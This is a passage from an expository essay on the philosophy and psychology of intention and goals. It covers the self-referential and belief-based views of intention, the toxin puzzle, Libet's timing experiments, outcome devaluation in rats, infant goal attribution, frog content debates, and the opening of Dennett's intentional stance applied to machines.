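Asarnow finds a more promising difference in what makes each remark a lie. A prediction is insincere if the speaker doesn't believe it, and an expression of intention is insincere if the speaker doesn't mean to do it. Anscombe noticed that a person can lie by saying they are going to do something even if they later do it. This is a good test for insincerity, but using it requires already knowing the difference between believing and intending.

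Grounds distinguish deciding from predicting much better than objects do. They don't distinguish deciding from wanting, though, because a fine evening is as good a reason for wanting a walk as for deciding to take one. Calling these grounds the formal objects of predictions and decisions, so that predictions aim at what is true and decisions at what is worth doing, would only rename Anscombe's result. It would also leave decisions and desires with much the same formal object.

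### Intentions that refer to themselves

In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle argued that an intention, unlike an ordinary belief or desire, represents itself as the cause of the action. The farmer intends, roughly, that this very intention should cause the farmer to sow today. Gilbert Harman had proposed a similar view in 1976. If they are right, the farmer's desire is satisfied as long as the farmer sows, while the intention is satisfied only if the farmer sows because of it.

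Searle wanted to explain why people can get what they intended without doing it intentionally. Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, quotes his example of a person who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas and succeeds. It would be odd to say that this person performed the intentional action of weighing 160 pounds. An intention can also cause the right movement by accident. In one standard case, a man intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. So it isn't enough for the content of an intention to include that the intention causes the action. It must also include that the intention does so in the right way, and there is no generally accepted account of what that way is.

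A simpler objection involves someone who intends to skip breakfast and then does so because they forget about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this intention as fulfilled, although the person didn't skip breakfast intentionally. On Searle's view, the intention was not fulfilled, because it did not cause the omission. It is more natural to say that the person did what they intended by luck, and to explain separately what it is to act intentionally.

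Many critics have also thought the content too complicated for simple agents. A toddler who reaches for a cup seems to intend to get it, but it is hard to believe that the toddler thinks about intentions or causes. Searle can reply that the self-reference need not involve such concepts. Proust describes him as finding the same structure in perception and memory, where it may seem less demanding. Someone who sees a tree has an experience that is accurate only if the tree is causing it, and even a small child can see a tree. The comparison supports Searle's reply, but it also suggests that the self-reference may be a condition we use to judge the state from outside, and not something the toddler represents. If so, it can't be the object of the toddler's intention in the sense required for sorting mental states by their objects.

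Self-reference also doesn't seem to be enough for an intention. An anxious speaker may think, "This very expectation that I'll blush is going to make me blush." The expectation refers to itself as the cause of the blushing, and it may well be correct, but the speaker doesn't intend to blush. Searle could exclude this case because blushing isn't an action. He would find it harder to exclude a nervous golfer who expects that the thought of hitting the ball into the lake will make them hit it there.

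### Settling what to do

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman argues that intentions are distinct states of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, and that they serve mainly as parts of plans. His 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* describes three ways in which they differ from even very strong desires. An intention controls what a person does when the time comes, unless something interferes. People also tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they use it as a starting point for working out what else to do.

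Suppose the farmer has decided to sow. The farmer is no longer considering mending the roof today, but may want to mend it as much as before. The farmer has to find the seed drill, and to refuse when a neighbour asks to borrow the tractor. Before the decision it was reasonable to want to do both jobs, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that there is time for only one. Planning like this lets people think about a problem when they have time and coordinate with others, who can arrange their own day around the sowing.

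Bratman's account works well where the options are equally good. If two fields are equally ready, the farmer can decide to sow one first without thinking it better. Davidson had identified intention with a judgement that an action is desirable, all told, and Bratman objected that this makes such a choice hard to understand. If the judgement is that one field is better, the farmer can't honestly make it. If it is only that a field is no worse than the other, the farmer can make it about both, and would then intend to sow both first. Deciding adds something to the farmer's opinions about the fields and desires for them. This is a good reason to treat a decision as more than a strong desire, and it holds even if the farmer is thinking about the same thing before and after deciding.

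Bratman also argued that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. It makes sense to aim at both targets and hope to hit one. A player who hits the left target does so intentionally, but intending to hit both would mean intending something the player knew to be impossible. Bratman concluded that the player intends only to try. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that are very like intentions, since the player still aims at each target. On either view, an observer couldn't tell what the player intends just from knowing which targets the player has in mind.

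Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, holds that plans don't need a separate kind of state, because intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, and such pairs can account for the facts Bratman relied on. On this view, the farmer intends to sow because they want a crop, for example, and believe that sowing will produce one. The view would need to explain further why the farmer who wants to mend the roof, and knows how, doesn't intend to.

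### Deciding as a kind of belief

David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and that this belief helps to bring the action about. In 1989 Velleman described intentions as self-fulfilling expectations. He argued that people want to understand what they are doing, and so want to do what they expect of themselves. Setiya drops this general desire for self-knowledge and says that the belief itself can guide and motivate the action. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further, holding that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it.

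The best evidence for this view comes from ordinary speech. People express an intention by saying what they will do, and it is odd to say "I intend to sow today, but I might not." When someone asks whether you will speak at a conference in February, you think about whether the trip is worth making rather than your record of turning up. Schwenkler treats this as a case where the same reasoning produces both the intention and the belief, as we should expect if they are the same thing. Once you decide to go, you book a hotel and keep the days free, as you would if you believed you would be there.

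However, people seem able to intend to do something without believing that they will do it. In one of Davidson's examples, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doesn't know whether he is succeeding. If he is, he seems to be making them intentionally. Someone recovering from paralysis may clench a numb fist behind their back without being sure that it is moving. A forgetful person may intend to post the bills on the way to work while doubting that they will remember. The view's defenders can say that these people intend only to try, though the forgetful person might not be confident even of trying. Setiya suggests, more plausibly, that forming an intention makes a person more confident of acting than they would otherwise be. This is a much weaker claim than that intentions are beliefs.

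Beliefs formed in this way also look like wishful thinking, as H. P. Grice complained in 1971. The farmer who decides to sow doesn't first gather evidence that they will sow. One reply is that the farmer knows the belief will be true once formed, because forming it will lead them to sow. But a person at the edge of a chasm who has no evidence that they can jump it isn't entitled to believe they can just because confidence would help.

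Bratman found a different problem with Velleman's original account. If people have a general tendency to do what they expect of themselves, somebody who expects to trip on a step should be inclined to trip. To exclude such expectations, a supporter of the belief view has to say more about where the belief came from or what it does. Marušić and Schwenkler appeal to its origin in practical reasoning, while Setiya appeals to what it does.

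In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark offers a compromise in which intending to act requires believing that one will act, but the intention is not itself a belief. He compares this to a planet, which must have a star to orbit but doesn't contain the star. So even if a belief accompanies every intention, it doesn't follow that the intention is a belief.

Both sides in these disputes distinguish a decision from a prediction by how each connects with the rest of the person's thinking, which doesn't help someone who wants to sort mental states by their objects. If Marušić and Schwenkler are right, the farmer's decision and prediction can both be beliefs with the same content, that the farmer will sow today, but the decision rests on reasons for sowing and the prediction on evidence. The two states differ because the decision settles the question for planning purposes, if Bratman is right.

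### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described a case in which a person has an excellent reason to intend something and no reason to do it. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will already be in your account by ten in the morning if you succeed, and you are free to change your mind. There are four possible outcomes:

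| At midnight | Tomorrow afternoon | What you get |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | You drink | $1,000,000 and a day of illness |
| You intend to drink | You don't drink | $1,000,000 |
| You don't intend to drink | You drink | A day of illness |
| You don't intend to drink | You don't drink | Nothing |

By the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and either way you are better off not drinking. You can work this out tonight, and if you expect to change your mind after midnight, you don't really intend to drink. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" to yourself doesn't seem to help either.

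Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. He argued that if they were inner performances or commands, you could easily produce one at midnight for a million dollars. The prize is a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. Intending resembles believing in this respect. If the billionaire offered the same sum for believing that the moon is made of cheese, you would have a good reason to want the belief but no evidence for it.

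The toxin puzzle shows that people form an intention based on considerations about the intended action, here drinking the toxin, and not on the benefits of having the intention. Imagining is different, since anyone could earn a million dollars offered for imagining that they were drinking the toxin.

But a state can have the right object and still not be an intention. The person muttering at midnight is thinking about drinking the toxin tomorrow afternoon, an action of their own that is still open and entirely up to them. A small desire to drink wouldn't win the prize either. If you were curious about the taste, you would want to drink the toxin in one respect, but the scanner would find no intention if you had already decided against drinking it because of the illness.

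Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, reject Kavka's verdict. Gauthier argued in the 1990s that it can be rational to carry out a plan if adopting and carrying it out leaves you better off than any alternative would. On his view, you can win the million by intending to drink, and should then drink. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, used a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but judged that action irrational. Even Gauthier thinks you form the intention by finding a reason to drink, so he agrees with Kavka that intentions respond to reasons for acting.

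Bratman and his opponents can both explain why the muttering fails. You expect to reopen the question in the morning, so you haven't settled on drinking and you don't believe that you will drink. Someone facing Kavka's scanner may also try sincerely to decide and remain unsure whether they have. Harry Frankfurt observed that someone may believe they have made up their mind, then discover when the time comes that the preference they thought they had adopted doesn't move them. If so, people can be wrong about whether they have made a decision. They can also be wrong about when they made one, and experimenters have tried to measure this.

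### Timing a decision

Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this question in 1983. Participants watched a spot of light move around a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flicked their wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, without planning when, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow electrical change called the readiness potential, which other researchers had discovered in the 1960s. It is too faint to see reliably before a single movement, so Libet's team averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements.

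When participants said they had not planned any of their movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved. They reported feeling the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. To check how accurately they could use the clock, the team also gave them weak pulses to the skin at random times, and participants misjudged the timing of these by about 50 milliseconds on average. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing the movement roughly a third of a second before the person is aware of deciding.

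That conclusion assumes that the start of the readiness potential marks a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that it mostly reflects background noise. In their model, activity *x* in the brain's motor system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In each short interval Δ*t* it changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

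Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to take part, and *k* is a leak that pulls high activity back down. The last term is noise, where *ξ* is a random number and *c* sets the size of the fluctuations. The push alone is too weak to reach the threshold, so the noise largely determines exactly when the person moves.

The slow build-up then appears because of how the researchers average their recordings. Suppose a casino finds the moment when each of a thousand gamblers first got a hundred pounds ahead, and averages their winnings at each point in the hour before. The average will climb smoothly towards a hundred pounds, even though the gamblers were having ordinary runs of luck and no one's win had begun an hour earlier. With suitable settings, the model reproduced both the shape of the readiness potential and the spread of waiting times before people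 moved.

Schurger's team tested the idea by asking participants to wait and make a spontaneous movement, as in Libet's experiment, but to move as quickly as they could if they heard a click, which came at unpredictable moments. If activity was near the threshold when the click came, the response should be fast. The fastest responses did follow a slow electrical change that resembled the readiness potential and began before the click. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it. On this account, the brain commits to moving in about the last 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to the time that Libet's participants reported.

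Later experiments have made it harder to treat the readiness potential as the sign of a decision. In 2010 Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller had people decide, after a tone, whether to tap a key. The electrical signal before a decision to tap was no stronger than before a decision not to. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had participants choose between charities. On some trials the chosen charity would get $1,000 and the other nothing, while on others both would get $500 whatever the choice. The usual readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the choices that affected the donations. Researchers still disagree about how much of the signal is averaged noise and how much is real preparation, but its start is no longer a safe standard for correcting people's reports.

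So Libet did not show that people notice their decisions a third of a second late. Better evidence that their reports are unreliable comes from experiments that changed the reports. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after participants pressed a button. The later the beep came, the later participants said they had decided to press. A beep after the movement can't have changed when they decided, so they must have worked out the time partly from when they seemed to have acted. In 2007 Hakwan Lau and colleagues found a similar effect with a magnetic pulse to the brain, which changed the reported time of the intention even when it came after the movement.

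The order of the questions also matters. Tomáš Dominik and colleagues (2017) asked some participants to report the time of their urge to move before they had ever practised reporting the time of the movement itself. These participants gave much the same time for both. Only people who had already reported the time of their movements placed the urge clearly earlier than the movement. In 2008 Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett tested intention without a clock. They played tones at random and told people to cancel a movement if they were already thinking of making it when a tone sounded. The intention appeared about 1.4 seconds before the movement, seven times the interval Libet found.

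These differences may partly arise because the question was vague. Libet used "urge", "wish", "intention" and "decision" to move almost interchangeably, and Alfred Mele has argued that this matters. The participants had decided to flick their wrists when they agreed to take part, and had left only the moment open. On each trial they may have noticed an urge, which is a desire, rather than a decision. If so, they confused one kind of state with another, though the instructions encouraged this, whereas in choice blindness people are wrong about what they chose.

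An urge to flick the wrist now and a decision to flick it now have the same object, so asking what the state was about would not have cleared up the confusion. But a person can feel the urge and hold still. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the readiness potential and turn on a red light when it predicted a movement. Participants could still stop themselves if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet's instructions gave participants no reason to hold back from an urge, so his experiment removed the most obvious way to tell an urge from a decision.

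## Goals in animals and infants

Rats and six-month-old babies can't report what they felt and when, as Libet's participants could. To find out what an animal or infant is after, researchers change something about the supposed object and see whether the behaviour changes too.

A single observation reveals little about an animal's goal. If a rat presses a lever and eats the pellet it releases, it may have pressed to get the pellet, or it may just press whenever it sees the lever. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A dog that walks past a bowl of meat may not want it, or may not know it is there. Bennett had already concluded in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) that one-off episodes cannot be interpreted, and that researchers need to study what the animal does across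 a class of situations.

### Lever pressing and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made one group averse to the food from the lever and a control group averse to the free food. Experiments of this kind create the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill after eating. Finally, both groups went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything.

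The rats that had developed an aversion to the food the lever delivered pressed it less than the control group did. No food came during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to food they disliked. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. The control group's results show that the difference wasn't just due to illness making rats sluggish, and a further test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

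Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. If devaluing the food reduces the pressing, they call it goal-directed. If not, they usually call it a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever or box triggers it without any thought of food. The rats that disliked the food still pressed a little, and Dickinson later speculated that this remaining pressing was habitual.

Researchers can also leave the food alone and change what the lever does, for example by making each press delay food that would otherwise arrive. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if it depends on both a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. Researchers test for the belief by changing what the lever does and for the desire by spoiling the food.

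Some behaviour that looks sensible fails this standard. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that learned that a small visual signal came before food and started pecking at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pigeon went hungry and eventually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking to get food, getting food without pecking should have encouraged it to leave the signal alone. In the wild, approaching signs of food usually leads to food, so the same tendency would look rational there.

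The experimenters distinguish the rat's belief from its desire by functional role, that is, by what changes each state and how the two combine to produce pressing. They can't distinguish the two states by what they are about, because both concern the food. They then identify the object of the desire as the thing whose loss of value reduces the pressing.

This can go wrong if the rat doesn't yet know that the food has lost its value. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that rats made ill once after drinking sugar solution kept pressing for it unless they had a chance to taste it again. But Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back even without a second taste. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain the conflict by how close an action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats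 to get sugar solution by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. The next day, rats that had been ill straight after drinking it did less of the second action but no less of the first. In another experiment, rats also did less of the first action once they had tasted the solution again.

A rat can keep working for something that would now disgust it, because it hasn't found out that its tastes have changed. This is a reason not to infer an animal's desires directly from what it likes, as Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking also suggests. A failed devaluation test may therefore show that the desire is out of date rather than absent.

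### What overtraining changes

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats with moderate training pressed a lever less once they no longer wanted the food it delivered, while rats with much more training kept pressing. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, which came at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Some trained for two days and others for seven. Before a test, each mouse could drink as much as it wanted of either its usual flavour or the other one. The mice trained for two days pressed less after filling up on their usual flavour, but those trained for seven pressed about equally either way. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, the mice trained for seven days became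 sensitive to the drink's value again.

Sorting mental states by what they are directed at works well here. Two mice can make the same movement at the same lever and get the same drink, even though only one of them is pressing to get the drink. The difference between a goal-directed action and a habit is whether the animal is acting to get the outcome.

Repetition alone doesn't produce habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone played. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. In the usual procedure, without a tone, about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit. In Bouton's experiments, habits developed when the rats could earn food during every tone, but not when they could earn it during only half of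 the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Habits can become goal-directed again, for instance in a new place or after an unexpected reward.

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, add that Adams's overtraining result has been hard to replicate on the kind of schedule he used, where food depends on the number of presses. Rats trained to make two responses for two different foods also tend to stay goal-directed. Watson and colleagues worry mainly that researchers infer a habit when they find no difference in responding for valued and devalued food. A small study may miss a real difference, and an animal may press because it is confused or exploring.

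It may also be pressing for something else. Jan De Houwer discusses people who go on eating stale popcorn at the cinema, which psychologists have treated as a standard case of habit. Perhaps these people think that even stale popcorn completes an evening at the cinema. If so, eating it is goal-directed, but the goal isn't a pleasant taste. Devaluation can show that an action isn't directed at a particular outcome as the experimenter describes it, but it can't show that the action has no goal.

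Experiments on people support this worry. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were sick of it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while people who had trained for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports a failure to repeat this result, and other groups have failed too. In later studies, many people ignored the devaluation after only a day's training, and some researchers took this to mean that habits had formed very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cost money instead of earning it. Among 107 participants, the amount of training made no difference, and most people were goal-directed. Habit-like responses were more common when the devaluation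 had worked less well. Weak devaluation therefore seems a better explanation than habits that form in a day, since a full person may still want snacks to take home.

An animal can also show goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the reward's value, and habitual behaviour, which does not, in the same situation. According to *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever after the reward had lost its value, but they licked less and checked less often for the reward.

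### Following a reach

Developmental psychologists have used a similar method to ask whether babies see other people's actions as having goals. When someone reaches for a different toy, the arm usually moves in a different direction too. In 1998 Amanda Woodward separated these two changes. Babies watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a ball and a bear, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. On some trials the arm took the old path and grasped the other toy, while on others it took a new path to the old toy. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new to them, so how long they looked indicates which change mattered to them.

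Nine-month-olds looked longer when the person took a different toy, but not when a rod about the size of an arm had touched the toys instead. Six-month-olds responded the same way to the hand but not to a mechanical claw. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern.

These babies distinguished actions by their objects, but they might have learned only that this hand goes with that toy, without attributing a goal. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that five-month-olds treated even a self-moving box as having a goal if it repeatedly approached a cone when a cylinder was also present. When only the cone had been present, the babies did not seem to expect the box to prefer it later. A simple association between box and cone should have formed in both cases, so this result suggests that babies look for evidence of a choice.

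In a 1995 experiment, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues kept the goal object the same and varied the obstacles. One-year-olds watched an animated small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight to the large one, although the straight path was the new movement. Babies who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in the way showed no such difference. The first group seems to have expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal. In 2008 Csibra found that babies of six and a half months attributed a goal even to a moving box, provided that it took different routes and each was efficient.

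The team first described this as taking the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. But in 2003 Gergely and Csibra argued that one-year-olds need not think about beliefs or desires. A baby can connect a movement with its end result and the obstacles in the way, and expect the movement to be a sensible way of reaching that result around them. This explains the looking times while crediting infants with simpler reasoning. It also means that an infant can recognise what an action is directed at before distinguishing the kinds of mental state behind it.

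In 2012 Erin Cannon and Woodward reported that, after the toys changed places, 11-month-olds looked ahead to the new location of the toy the hand had been reaching for. Kerstin Ganglmayer and colleagues tried to reproduce this in two laboratories in 2019, but the infants anticipated the hand's old path instead. This makes it doubtful that goals guide infants' predictions from moment to moment. It doesn't contradict Woodward's original result, since being surprised by an event is easier than predicting it.

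Researchers also disagree about whether babies need to act for themselves before they can understand action. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds, who couldn't yet pick things up, mittens that stuck to toys. Only babies who had used the mittens looked longer at a reach for a new toy. But in 2019 Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke tested 152 babies of the same age and found that, even without such practice, they looked longer at an inefficient reach if the hand made an object change on contact. They showed no clear preference when the hand merely picked up the object. So practice probably helps, but some sensitivity to efficient action seems to come earlier.

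### Whether infants pass the test themselves

The babies in Woodward's study were judging someone else's reach, and a looking-time study can't show that a baby has goals of its own. To show that, researchers need to change the value of something the baby is working for and see whether the baby's behavior changes.

In 2009 Ben Kenward and colleagues taught young children to get an object out of a box by pressing a button. They then made the object more valuable to some of the children. After it disappeared again, two-year-olds in this group were more likely to press the button than other two-year-olds. Children of 14 and 19 months showed no such difference. Taken at face value, the evidence suggests that babies can attribute a goal to someone else at six months but still fail a standard test for having goals themselves at 19 months.

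The studies mainly show that "having a goal" covers several abilities. Aiming a movement at a toy comes much earlier than choosing an action based on both what it will bring about and how much one wants that result. Newborns already direct some of their movements at things, and by eight months babies will pull a cloth to bring a distant toy within reach. The results therefore don't show that 14-month-olds have no goals. As Kenward's team noted, the younger children might not have learned exactly what the button did, might not have come to want the object more, or might have done both without connecting the button to the object they wanted.

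### What the frog is snapping at

Experimenters can test whether a rat is working for the chocolate drink by offering it vanilla. It is much harder to tell what a goal is directed at when the animal can't distinguish the candidates. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets flicked past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. If such a signal leads to a snap, the signal might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

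Many philosophers try to answer this by asking what the signal is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on such theories, what a state represents depends at least partly on functions, such as those that natural selection has given to the systems that use it. If the frog's system is for catching flies, then a snap at a pellet is a mistake. But nearly all the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies or other food. Jerry Fodor objected that it is equally true that selection favoured snapping at flies and that it favoured snapping at small dark moving things. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this the main objection to such theories, because an indeterminate function gives the state an indeterminate content.

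Fred Dretske responded in 1986 by setting a stricter requirement for saying that an animal's state is about something as distant as a fly. If only one kind of stimulus can produce the state, we might as well say that it represents that stimulus. But if the animal can recognise the same thing by sight, smell and sound, and can learn new signs of it, the stimuli have only the thing itself in common, so the state can be about that thing. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske also held that a state is a belief only if it came to control the animal's behaviour through learning, partly because of what it indicates. The rat at the lever could qualify, but a frog that snaps by inborn reflex would not.

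Ruth Millikan instead explains what the signal represents by looking at the systems that use it. The frog's tongue and stomach do their job of feeding it only if there is food in front of it, so the signal represents food and a snap at a pellet is a mistake. This explains why snapping is worth the effort, but the theory can attribute surprisingly sophisticated thoughts to an animal. In 1992 Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, some of which inherit a liking for red light. This liking leads them uphill each morning to see the sunrise, away from predators called snorfs in the valley below. They survive because they avoid snorfs, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that their state represents somewhere free of snorfs. Yet a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one, so it is more natural to say that it just likes red.

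Karen Neander looked at what produces the signal. *Seeing Past Causes*, by Collier, summarises the 2017 version of her theory as the claim that a simple perceptual state has the content F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. Neander relied on research showing that toads hunt a small bar moving lengthwise, as a worm does, but tend to ignore the same bar moving sideways. The toad's brain picks out a visible pattern, and food matters because animals that responded to the pattern got fed. On this account, the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly.

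Dragonflies raise the same difficulty as frogs. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. Their activity makes the dragonfly change course, and it catches its prey 95 per cent of the time. We can describe the neurons as detecting prey or as detecting small moving targets, and further recordings won't rule out either description.

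Neander's answer seems better for explaining what an animal can tell apart, and Millikan's for explaining why the response is useful. Their disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to sort simple mental states by what they are directed at, because we are much surer of what the frog's signal does than of what it is about. A researcher can establish that the signal makes the frog snap under suitable conditions without knowing whether the frog is after food or dark specks.

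### Davidson's doubts about dogs

Davidson thought that a similar problem prevents us from crediting dogs with definite beliefs. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat up a tree and keeps barking up at it after the cat has slipped away. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree. We could equally say it believes that a small furry thing is in the tree, or that something chaseable is in the tallest object in the yard. For a person these could be different beliefs, because someone might hold one and reject another. Davidson argued that only speech could justify such fine distinctions (*Animal Minds*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

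David Armstrong replied that we usually mean only to pick out the situation that the dog's belief is about, which "the cat is in the tree" does well enough. He said we aren't usually trying to describe how the dog thinks of the cat. Others have argued that experiments could tell us more about that. If the dog chased squirrels and rolling balls in the same way, "something chaseable" would be a better description than "cat". Researchers already use this method on rats, and there is no obvious reason to give it up just because its results will be coarser than English.

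Davidson also argued that nobody can have a belief about a cat without many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and can move. This requirement is probably too strict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that no two people share all their background beliefs either, so by this standard two people might never have beliefs about the same thing.

His main argument was that a believer must have the concept of belief, and that nobody can have that concept without language. He used surprise as an example. If I think I have a coin in my pocket and find none, I am surprised, and he held that this involves realising that my belief was false. But the dog can change its beliefs without thinking about them. When it notices the cat on the fence, it can stop watching the tree and run to the fence. The rats that pressed less after devaluation also took new information into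 account, presumably without considering whether their earlier beliefs had been true.

### Directed at something, but without content

Daniel Hutto accepts that we can't give the dog's belief a definite content, but denies that this shows the dog has no belief. In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* (2013), he argues that the most basic beliefs are directed at situations without representing them as being a certain way. He thinks teleological theories can explain what an animal's response targets, but not how the animal thinks of the target. If natural selection explains why frogs respond to flies, it explains equally well why they respond to small dark moving things, since in their environment these are the same. So it can't determine whether a frog thinks of its target as a fly or as a small dark moving thing. Hutto concludes that there is no fact about how the frog thinks of its target,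 and that it can catch flies without thinking of them in any particular way.

This seems a reasonable way to describe a frog snapping at a real fly. Malcolm's dog is harder, because the cat has gone. If the dog's belief is directed at the cat's being in the tree, its object is a situation that doesn't exist. Hutto allows for this by saying that beliefs can be directed at merely possible situations. But then the dog's state is about a way things might be but aren't, which is close to saying that it misrepresents them. Hutto can answer that the barking is merely unsuccessful, like a key after the lock has been changed. It is less clear that this captures what is wrong when the dog stares up at an empty tree.

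Even if Hutto is right, the dog's mental states could not be distinguished by their objects alone. The dog both wants the cat and believes it is there, and on Hutto's account neither of these basic states has content that could differ from the other's. Hutto himself says that beliefs count as beliefs, rather than another attitude such as hoping, because of their role in thought and action.

### States that describe and direct at once

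It may not make sense to ask whether some animals believe something, though Davidson and Hutto both assume it does. Tamar Gendler describes the frog's state as an "alief", a single response that includes perceiving a small round black object ahead, being attracted to it as food, and moving the tongue towards it. Part of this response resembles a belief and part resembles a desire, but there is no sign that the frog combines two separate states.

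In 1995 Millikan called representations of this sort "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen finds food, her call both indicates that food is there and directs her chicks to come. A honeybee's dance indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. The chick can run to its mother without having to reason from a belief about food and a desire to eat. In Millikan's view, separate beliefs and desires are a later and more demanding achievement, because an animal that has them also needs a way to combine them.

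A hungry frog snaps more readily than a full one, but this doesn't show that the visual signal is a sort of belief and hunger a separate desire. A thermostat's off switch also determines whether the heating comes on in a cold room, and nobody would call the switch a desire for warmth. Evidence of a separate desire would be that the frog can use what it has learned about flies in some other way when its needs change. Adams and Dickinson's rats did something like this when they kept what they had learned about the lever but used it differently once the food had lost its value.

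Someone who sorts mental states by content can reply that the hen's call has two contents, that there is food here and that the chicks are to come. That works for the hen, but Millikan suggested that human intentions also both describe and direct, and their two contents are the same. A farmer's intention to sow today guides the sowing and also represents it as something that will happen, so that the farmer can plan around it. Some theories of the brain go further and explain both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between expectation and reality. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think that such theories risk leaving key parts of behaviour unexplained, and contrast them with theories that use separate states for what is most probable and what is most valuable. The same pellet can be both, but a rat that expects it and a rat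 that wants it will still act differently when the pellet makes them ill.

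## Goals and beliefs in machines

Engineers can copy a machine exactly, run it a thousand times from the same starting point and read every number stored inside it, none of which anyone can do with a rat. These methods don't directly show what goals the machine has, or whether it has any.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett treated whether a machine has goals as mainly a question about prediction. If you were playing chess against a computer, you could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, which he called the physical stance, but you would never finish. On the design stance, you assume the machine works as its makers intended and follow its program step by step, which is also far too slow for a good chess program. The practical choice is the intentional stance, in which you treat the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules and the position, and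 expect the move a rational player would make.

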